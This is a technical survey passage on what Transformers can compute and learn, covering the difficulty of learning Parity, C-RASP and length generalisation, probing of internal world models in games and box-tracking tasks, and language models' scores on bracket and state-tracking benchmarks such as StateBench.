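Hand-built networks can compute Parity at any length, even with causal masking, but training rarely produces one. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer Transformers with causal masking on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so the networks saw practically every string many times. Over five runs, they still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

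A network of this size could store all 256 answers, so limited expressivity does not explain the failure. Length does not explain it either, because the networks failed on the same strings they had trained on.

### Solutions that break easily

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. It settles near a minimum, where no small step reduces the loss further. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights increase the loss a lot. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that Transformers can compute Parity on long strings only in very sharp minima.

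Their theorem uses average sensitivity as(n), the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer for strings of n bits. It is n for Parity, about √n for majority and 1 for the task of reporting the first bit. To measure sharpness, they make a random change Δ of size ρ to the weights θ and average the squared change in the output T over all strings x:

S(ρ, n) = average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

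Suppose the network has L layers, vectors of d numbers with d > 12L, and outputs between −1 and 1. Then:

lim_{ρ→0} lim inf_{n→∞} S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf_{n→∞} as(n)/(2n) − L · exp(−Ω(d))

Here lim inf is the lowest level that a quantity keeps returning to as n grows. Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d, so the last term is negligible in a wide network. If the outputs are exactly −1 or 1, the 2 disappears. For Parity, the bound is then close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For Majority, as(n)/n shrinks to zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

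Any fixed change to the weights, however small, makes the network fail once the strings are long enough, but the theorem does not give the length at which this happens.

Layer normalisation makes Transformers that compute Parity sensitive to small changes in their weights. Each bit of a long input has little influence, so the network has to magnify that influence, either with large weights or by normalising vectors whose entries are almost equal. A random change to the weights usually moves those entries apart, so the normalisation magnifies much less and single bits no longer affect the answer. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that a small change to one parameter of their hand-built network greatly increased its loss.

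To test the theorem, Hahn and Rofin trained networks without causal masking, each on strings of one length between 4 and 30 bits, with ten runs per task and length. They added random noise to the weights to measure sharpness. For Parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. When the task was to compute the majority, the first bit or the average of the bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the network learned the task.

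The experiments excluded runs that failed to learn, so these results describe the solutions that training found. It is plausible that sharpness also explains why other runs find no solution, but the theorem is about the minima, not the path that training takes to them.

To test the preference more directly, they also labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The networks' labels for the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the original. New networks trained on all 1,024 strings had flatter minima for this filled-in function than for the original.

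### Counting programs

Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. In the flip-flop task, a model must report which of two values was last written to a variable. The last write in a random string is usually within a few symbols of the end, and changing any symbol before it doesn't affect the answer. Average sensitivity is therefore small at every length, yet trained Transformers are unreliable on inputs longer than those in training.

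C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, gives a different account. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at every position. Its only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". This program recognises Dyck-1:

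```
opens(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i with "("
closes(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with ")"
bad(i)    = opens(i) < closes(i)
errors(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
valid(i)  = opens(i) = closes(i) and errors(i) = 0
```

The program works like the two-layer averaging network described earlier, with counts in place of averages.

Whether a task has a C-RASP program depends on whether counts contain enough information.

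| Task | C-RASP program |
|---|---|
| Dyck-1, any nesting depth | Yes |
| Dyck-(k,D) | Yes |
| Dyck-k with two or more types, any nesting depth | No |
| Latest value of a variable | No |
| Parity | No |

With bounded nesting, a program can keep separate counts for each level and bracket type. Completed pairs cancel out, so the bracket still open at a level is of the type with more openings than closings there. Overwritten values do not cancel, so a program cannot tell from the totals which write came last. Such programs cannot compute parity either, because as a count grows, any comparison of it with a constant eventually settles on one answer, while the parity keeps alternating.

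*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) proves the negative result for several bracket types. The result follows from a limit proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024): in any task with a C-RASP program, the first N symbols can affect the next N only through on the order of log N bits of information. But 1,000 opening brackets of two types can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings, each of which needs different closing brackets, so the second half depends on 1,000 bits of information from the first. For the same reason, no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers.

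### What the conjecture guarantees

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that Transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that have short programs in a related language, RASP-L. Huang and colleagues made this conjecture precise for C-RASP and proved part of it for an idealised learner.

For each maximum length n, the learner is given the correct answers to all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. Among the Transformers that reproduce these answers, it picks one close to the simplest. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on position-based attention between distant tokens. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen Transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols for every sufficiently large n.

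The proof works by elimination. Because the program corresponds to a Transformer of limited complexity, the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner stops choosing that algorithm once the training data include that length.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to real training, which uses only a sample of the inputs and does not search for the simplest network. The guarantee also does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for programs with two levels of counting, like the one for Dyck-1, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general. The theorem behind the guarantee leaves open whether, on a task without a C-RASP program, a network could generalize to inputs twice as long as those in training.

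The experimental support is stronger. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages in Bhattamishra and colleagues' benchmark and proved that the other four have none. Networks with position encodings generalised on the 13 and failed on the four, which included Parity and the overwriting task. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also fit this pattern. For example, networks could copy longer strings only if no symbol occurred twice.

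### How many layers a program needs

The number of layers limits how deeply a program can nest its counts. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that Transformers with k layers recognise exactly the languages defined by C-RASP programs with k levels of counting. The proof applies to Transformers without position encodings and with fixed precision everywhere except inside the attention sum. The program for Dyck-1 has two levels, because `errors` counts positions found by comparing other counts.

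For networks of this kind, failing at Parity on unlimited lengths is therefore a limit of expressivity rather than a failure of training. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) also rules out Parity for networks that have no position encodings and use fixed precision throughout. The known Parity constructions use position encodings.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that each additional layer lets a Transformer recognise more languages. Their examples are strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as `aabbbaab` with four. A network with k layers can recognise strings with k + 2 blocks but not those with k + 3. Trained networks came close to this prediction.

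| Blocks | Layers needed | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

In the last row, the network has enough layers to represent a solution, but training did not fully find one.

### Which automata have a counting program

Working out by hand whether an automaton has a C-RASP program can be hard. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when a cascade of bounded bracket matchers can recognise it. An algorithm can test this in time polynomial in the size of the language's monoid.

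The test separates two languages that look almost identical. The first consists of strings built from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, and the second of strings built from `ab` and `aabb`. If a counts as +1 and b as −1, the running total in the first language goes below zero only in a `bbaa` block, where it must reach −2 exactly once. A program can check this by comparing how many b's have brought the total to −1 with how many have brought it to −2. In the second language, a block may reach 2 or turn back at 1, so a program cannot tell from such counts whether the current block has already reached 2. Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and trained networks generalised very differently on the two.

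Yang, Veseli and colleagues then trained networks without position encodings on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for the languages in C-RASP and fell quickly for the others. They chose the best settings by accuracy on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 starting points per language, and plotted the best run. This selection makes the failures outside C-RASP more convincing, but it also means the successes don't show how a typical run performs.

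### Where the predictions failed

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories on the same tasks. To test length generalisation, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using three network sizes, nine position encodings and five runs of each combination. They counted a task as solved if at least one network scored above 90% at every size, after correcting for guessing. C-RASP made the most correct predictions, 16 out of 19 at the training sizes and 13 out of 16 on longer inputs. Membership in TC0 predicted 10 and 8 correctly, respectively.

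Two of the three mistakes on longer inputs concern brackets. Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with a nesting depth of at most 4 both have C-RASP programs. Networks learned both languages at every training size, but none generalised to size 256. This is hard to reconcile with the results on 125 languages. The experiments differ in ways that could matter, including the length of the training strings, the number of starting points, and the required output. Altabaa and colleagues asked for the full set of permitted next symbols at every position, while Yang, Veseli and colleagues asked for the automaton's state.

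The third mistake was in the other direction. Basic C-RASP cannot compare the contents of two positions, so it cannot express one-hop induction, the single-step version of the lookup task that Sanford and colleagues studied, but some trained networks generalised on it. Extensions of the language fill part of this gap. Huang and colleagues' version, which can refer to neighbouring positions, expresses a variant of the task, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) adds a matching operation with a similar guarantee.

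Even when a C-RASP program for a task exists, it may be far too long. Altabaa and colleagues prove that any C-RASP program for a lookup task with m-bit keys has size at least on the order of 2ᵐ/m, while a single softmax head can do the task using vectors with only on the order of m numbers.

Program length also explains an apparent counterexample, in which trained networks fail to generalise on restricted versions of Parity that C-RASP can express. If a string may contain at most 100 ones, a C-RASP program can check whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two simpler fragments of C-RASP, the number of training examples sufficient for generalisation is at most exponential in the program's size. The list of even counts grows in proportion to the maximum count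 k, so the bound for Parity is exponential in k. A program that tests whether there are more than k ones has size only about log k, so its bound is polynomial in k, and networks generalise well on that task. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that Parity needs so many examples. But the Parity bound is consistent with the brittle shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found, in which networks seem to memorise which counts are even.

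Sensitivity also doesn't always predict what networks learn. At the training sizes, its predictions were right for six of the nine tasks it covers. Networks learned the parity of two or three fixed positions, as the theory predicts, but not the parity of two or three positions named in the input, even though that task is no more sensitive.

### What better training can repair

For some tasks, these failures clearly reflect poor training choices. Position encodings matter a great deal, and the best choice depends on the task. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, sine and cosine encodings worked for looking up a numbered item, and relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. Only networks without position encodings generalised on Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting, and they did so in just one run of one combination of settings. Altabaa and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which specially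 designed encodings made long addition work, although addition has no C-RASP program.

Leaving out position encodings, as the theory often does, can worsen generalization to longer inputs. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, networks without them failed as soon as inputs exceeded the training length, even at tracking variables whose values never change, a task that C-RASP can express. Networks with rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, kept working on inputs up to roughly ten times that length.

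More data helped with addition and with combining several looked-up items. It is unlikely to help with Parity in Altabaa and colleagues' setting, where the networks could not fit even eight-bit strings. None of the combinations of network size and position encoding that the team tested solved Parity on longer inputs either.

The evidence on curriculum, the order in which a network sees its training examples, is limited. In the state-tracking benchmark's experiments, sorting sequences of variable swaps from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference to Transformers without position encodings and slightly helped those with rotary encodings at the training lengths. This was only one ordering on one kind of task, so other curricula might do better.

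Training on intermediate results has worked better. Altabaa and colleagues' networks could not learn to determine whether a given connection exists in a graph when trained only on the final answer, but they could when training also covered every individual connection. For Parity, writing the running parities as a chain of thought keeps the sensitivity of each step constant regardless of string length. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks this way, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

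## Do language models keep track of a world state internally?

Some language models do, in a limited sense. Researchers have read board positions out of networks trained on game moves, and have changed the networks' predictions by editing the internal representations of those positions. But a network can contain a readable state and still represent its world inaccurately. The open language models that researchers have examined on changing scenes seem to work out the relevant part of a scene when a question arrives, rather than keep a running record of the whole scene.

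### Reading out a state

Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a state, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied, from a network's internal vectors. As with the readout of stack depth in networks trained on brackets, a probe's success does not by itself show that the network uses the information, and it may not even show that the network tracked the state.

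*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) shows how a probe's overall accuracy can mislead. An earlier study had probed two language models on texts about seven beakers whose contents someone pours, mixes or drains, and the probe gave the right contents for 75–76% of the beakers. But each instruction changes at most two beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the correct answer was the initial contents. In many other cases the beaker ended up empty, often after an instruction that stated the result directly, such as "drain the fourth beaker". Only 12.4% of the cases required following changes through the text, and the probe was right on 3.1% of those.

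Editing the vectors gives better evidence, because it shows whether the output changes to fit the edited state. Researchers can also test whether the model's predictions are consistent with one another, without examining the vectors.

### Chess and Othello

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) trained a 12-layer Transformer on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as a starting square and a target square. This notation made it possible to test the network without a probe. After 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, the researchers added the square of one piece, such as f1, and the network had to predict a square that the piece could legally move to.

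The network's answer was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% for other pieces that could have moved. With only 15,000 training games, the first figure fell to 74.0%. The network was less good at listing every legal move. Toshniwal and colleagues checked as many of its top choices as the piece had legal targets (five choices for five targets, for example), and on average 85.6% of them were legal. They expected this weaker result because real games contain sensible moves rather than all legal ones.

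They also trained networks on games that named the moving piece in a random 15% of moves, so that they could directly test whether a network could locate a knight. The answers were almost always right. Restricting attention to the latest 50 tokens, about 25 moves, made the original network perform worse, especially with less training data. A chess position contains nearly everything needed to find the legal moves, so this suggests that the network partly relied on going back over earlier moves.

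Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, which makes Othello a harder case for simple lookup. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games, each written only as a list of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with any opening was still only 0.02%.

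A two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares using activations from the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, while always guessing "empty" would misclassify 47%. The untrained network is the right comparison because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

Linear probes at first got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels, which marked each disc as black or white. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe works with those labels.

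Li, Hopkins and colleagues then adjusted the vectors at the latest move until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edits could control the predictions, so the network was using the board that the probe had found. Later layers drew on unedited vectors and partly restored the original disc, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at each layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such networks learn the board.

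### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The game studies do not establish how a network computes the state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using rearrangements of three or five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each and trained small language models, mostly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, to give the order of the objects after every step.

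They found two methods. The first is the pairwise merging from the theory of shortcuts, in which each round doubles the number of rearrangements that a position covers. The second starts by working out whether the final order is even or odd. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, so the network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The network then narrows down the remaining 60 by merging in pairs.

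To tell the methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. While the network processed the altered sequence, they replaced its vectors at one layer, from the start up to a chosen position, with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the relevant information was still somewhere in that stretch. In networks that merge in pairs, the information moves towards the end in increasingly long jumps, so the stretch they had to replace grew exponentially with depth. In the parity-based networks, replacing a stretch at the middle layers often restored only part of the answer and left its parity wrong.

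Probes, attention and errors on longer sequences pointed to the same division.

| Evidence | Pairwise merging | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final order | Improves roughly exponentially with each layer | Same |
| Probe for parity | Works only at the last layer, or not at all | Works from early layers |
| Highest parity score of any head, three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity score of any head, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |
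| Errors as sequences get longer | Order and parity fail at the same length | Order fails before parity |

The parity score is the share of sequence lengths at which a head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones.

Nothing in the results looked like step-by-step simulation. The networks also did not use the shortcut that solves the three-object task in a fixed number of layers. The order of the training data alone could determine whether a network learned pairwise merging or the parity-based method. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended towards pairwise merging if they had been pretrained on text and towards the parity-based method if they had not. Training a network on parity first reliably produced the parity-based method. This was a disadvantage, because networks that merged in pairs generally stayed accurate on longer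 sequences.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that finding a method's pattern in a network does not prove that the network uses exactly that method, even though each method must produce its pattern. They also trained the network with the correct order after every rearrangement, which ordinary text rarely supplies.

### Near-perfect directions from an incoherent map

A network can predict legal next steps without tracking much of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

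Their alternative uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite automata. In the smallest automaton for a language, for any two different states, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. This gives two tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow a continuation that is valid after only one of the sequences only after that sequence.

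Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained some on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Separating continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
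| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when Vafa and colleagues overrode 1% of its turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, only 66% of its routes were still valid. When they overrode 10% of its turns, 6% of routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they overrode half of its turns.

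They also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random mistakes do not explain this, because corrupting true routes at the same error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

The same-state test is strict. A pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations has a step with a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. Many of the failures behind a score of 50% could therefore be small disagreements. The detour results are more persuasive, because there the network produces routes that don't exist on the map.

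The tests gave opposite results for the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated identical boards alike 98% of the time and kept making legal moves after detours. The one trained on tournament games scored 0% on the same-state test and failed to keep making legal moves when detours replaced 10% of its moves. Random games are more varied, but there were also far more of them, 20 million against about 140,000, including those set aside for validation. The Manhattan data has the same imbalance, so either variety or quantity could explain the difference.

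Language models of that period were inconsistent too. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, and so should have allowed the same further clues, GPT-4 accepted the same ones for both sets only 21% of the time. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53%.

### Objects in boxes

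Kim and Schuster designed a test in ordinary English that avoids the beaker problem. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put in, remove or move objects. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". They scored boxes separately by how many operations had affected them.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the initial description. A GPT-3.5 model still gave a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to that box. The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on large amounts of code, and one of them did well without training on human feedback, so Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code caused the better performance. Programs require tracking the values of variables, so code may give a stronger training signal for tracking state than prose does.

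*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compares entity tracking in pairs of open models, where one model in each pair had additional training on code. The extra code training clearly improved tracking in the Llama 2 family at 13 and 70 billion parameters and in the DeepSeek pair, but only slightly in two smaller models. Additional training on mathematics helped little. The code models had also trained for longer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of code.

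*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) suggests that tracking doesn't need a large model. The task was to choose between two continuations of a short story in which someone tidies a room. People were right 79.3% of the time, and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. Replacing the objects with invented words made almost no difference.

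These stories are easier than the boxes because the sentence that last moves an object also names the object and its new place, so a model can locate the object by finding that one sentence. Pythia's training data contained code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, so their result does not show that tracking can develop without training on code.

Kim and Schuster had tested a version that prevents this kind of lookup by using operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 3". GPT-3.5's accuracy fell towards chance as the number of operations grew. If one box is empty, three such moves can swap the contents of two others, so with no limit on the number of moves, this version is as hard as the shell game with five cups.

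### How the box task works inside a model

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internal activations of three open models during the original box task. Most of their results are for CodeLlama-13B. They trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate, counting only objects the text had mentioned. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

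The model therefore seems to collect the information relevant to a box once the input specifies which box matters. The box's earlier and later contents became readable at around the same layers, so the model does not apply the operations one after another through its layers. If it did, the earlier contents would be readable in lower layers and the later contents in higher ones.

The model handles removal with a shortcut. When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the word "jar" in a way that makes it a less likely answer for every box. The shortcut is harmless on the original test because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote new examples where the shortcut should cause errors and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

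| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that does not contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. The larger model did much better, and both models are much less capable than the current best ones, so newer models may not share this fault. Still, the original test could not have revealed the fault, whatever the accuracy.

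### World models or bundles of rules

The case for world models relies heavily on Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the Othello network as a compelling example of a model that updates an internal picture of a changing world. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The rival view is that such a network has learned "a bag of heuristics", a phrase from the title of a 2024 analysis that Li, Guo and Andreas cite.

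These views are partly compatible. If a bundle of local rules gives the right state in every case, it is a correct model of the world, even if it is untidy. A model should be judged by whether its rules still hold in cases that training did not cover. By that standard, the Othello network trained on random games has a good world model, but the Manhattan networks trained on shortest routes do not. CodeLlama removes objects with a local rule that happened to work on the test.

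In either case, a fixed number of layers limits how a network can update its state. Information only moves up through the layers, so the network cannot take the finished board from the previous move and change it, but has to work out much of the board again from the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello network. With only one round of attention, that network cannot use the board after move 10 to compute the board after move 11, so it must estimate the board directly from the list of moves.

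A network that works out the state from scratch can still get it exactly right. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so theorems about unlimited length don't rule out an eight-layer network that gets every board right. Pairwise merging is also exact up to a limited number of swaps, although its middle layers contain the combined effects of stretches of the sequence rather than the state at each moment. At unlimited length, the conditional TC0 limit on tracking five objects applies whether a network has learned one clean algorithm or thousands of small rules.

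## How do language models score on bracket and state-tracking tests?

The older tests, which use short bracket strings and a handful of swaps, are now mostly too easy for the best models. StateBench, a 2026 benchmark with up to 64,000 updates per problem, is much harder. Four leading models did well when they needed only the latest value written to each variable, but when the answer depended on a long chain of updates, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

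### Short puzzles in BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks for language models. Its best-known subset, BIG-Bench Hard, dates from 2022 and contains 23 tasks on which models had not yet beaten the average human rater. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), each task has 250 examples and two kinds of prompt, one showing only answers and one showing a worked chain of thought. With chain-of-thought prompts, OpenAI's Codex model beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23.

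In the bracket task, the model receives a Dyck-4 string without its last closing brackets and has to supply all of them. *Failures Pave the Way* (2023) gives the example `[ { [`, for which the answer is `] } ]`.

In the shuffled-objects task, a model has to track who holds which object after a series of swaps. For example, Alice holds a red ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a green one. Alice and Claire swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Bob. Bob ends up with the green ball. The task has versions with three, five and seven people, and each version has as many swaps as people.

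Older models did poorly on these tasks. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) reports these scores for two Llama 2 models:

| Task | Guessing | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | near 0% | 8.4% | 32.4% |
| Three objects | 33.3% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Five objects | 20.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Seven objects | 14.3% | 11.2% | 18.4% |

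The NC1-completeness of tracking five or seven objects through an unlimited number of swaps can't explain these scores. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 17 layers are enough for seven swaps, and both Llama models have more layers than that.

Asking for a chain of thought did not reliably improve bracket scores. In *Failures Pave the Way*, it lowered them. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports 94.8% for Google's PaLM 2-L, both with no instruction and with "Let's think step by step". An instruction found by automated search raised this to 100%. A string with only three open brackets hardly needs a written stack, and each written step is another chance to make a mistake. The papers may not have marked answers in the same way, so the gap between PaLM and Llama is only approximate.

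BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces every task in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar ability. When the benchmark was introduced, the best models averaged 9.8% to 44.8% accuracy, according to LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. Gemma 4 31B now leads the site's list of nine models with 74.4%. These averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show how well a model handles brackets or swaps.

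### Nesting with and without reasoning

Longer inputs make bracket matching difficult again for models that answer directly. Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off, on the same kinds of task as their small trained networks. They used eight sizes from 8 to 128, with 128 examples of each. Output limits cut off some long answers to bracket problems, but only at sizes where accuracy was near zero anyway.

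Reasoning before answering can greatly improve a model's accuracy on questions about nested English sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences like the one in its title, of increasing complexity. At level 6, Claude answered 18.0% of the hard questions correctly without thinking first and 58.8% with thinking. When the sentences described implausible events, the figures were 15.6% and 60.8%.

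On easy questions at that level, thinking raised Claude's score by 48.9 percentage points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones. This suggests that, without thinking, Claude often relied on what usually happens in the world instead of working out the sentence structure. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so this explanation may not apply to other models.

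### Four tiers from one sequence

StateBench comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Each problem sets starting values for 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and a temporary one, then updates them many times, and the model must give the final values. Problems range from about ten to 64,000 assignments, and the longest prompts have nearly a million tokens.

The generator first creates a problem for the hardest tier, general finite, by mixing swaps with steps that overwrite a variable. For example, `a` might start at 8 and hold 4 by the time a step copies the 10 in `c` into it. The generator then rewrites the steps to make the other three versions.

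| Tier | The same step | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General finite | `a ← c` | 0.75 |
| Soluble | `a ← a + 6` | 0.76 |
| Aperiodic | `a ← 10` | 0.08 |
| r-trivial | `a ← 8` | 0.08 |

Sensitivity here is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. Additions in the soluble tier wrap around at a maximum value. All four versions have the same number of variables and make assignments at the same positions, so a difference in scores between tiers reflects the kind of update more than problem length.

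This design also makes problems in the two lower tiers easier than their length suggests. In the r-trivial tier, every assignment to `a` writes 8, so any one of them gives the answer. In the aperiodic tier, only the last write to each variable matters. With at most 17 variables, these last writes will usually all be near the end, even in a problem with thousands of steps.

The general finite and soluble tiers have no such shortcut. In the source problem, 1 to 64 of the steps overwrite a variable with a new value, and the rest move existing values around. So in a problem with 64,000 assignments, a final value can depend on tens of thousands of steps.

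### Networks trained on the benchmark

The researchers first trained small networks of 275 million parameters on StateBench itself. The training problems had 8 to 256 assignments, and the test problems had up to 64,000. Besides Transformers, they tested Gated DeltaNet, the linear recurrent network used in Olmo Hybrid, with and without negative eigenvalues.

| Network | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
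|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encodings | Fails just beyond the training lengths | Fails on longer problems | Does not fully learn the training lengths |
| Transformer, rotary encodings | Works to about 10 times the training length | Fails on longer problems | Does not fully learn the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Perfect on longer problems | Perfect on longer problems | Fails just beyond the training lengths |
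| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | Perfect on longer problems | Perfect on longer problems | Works to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like Gated DeltaNet. The networks that could learn the general finite tier were less accurate on problems with higher sensitivity.

Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues succeeded on the soluble tier, which was surprising because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such networks cannot compute Parity. Their proof assumes exact multiplication, and the StateBench paper shows that rounding can get around this limit.

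Suppose the memory holds the numbers 0.12 and 0.15, and each 1 in the input multiplies it by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). In exact arithmetic, applying this matrix twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the memory stops changing after the first 1. If the network rounds every product to two decimal places, the memory instead alternates between (0.11, 0.16) and (0.12, 0.15), which records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This proves that a solution exists, but the trained networks may have found a different one.

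### Open language models

The next experiments used StateBench to test language models that had no special training for it. The largest were Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose among five possible final states, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The inputs had up to 128,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest inputs the models had seen in training.

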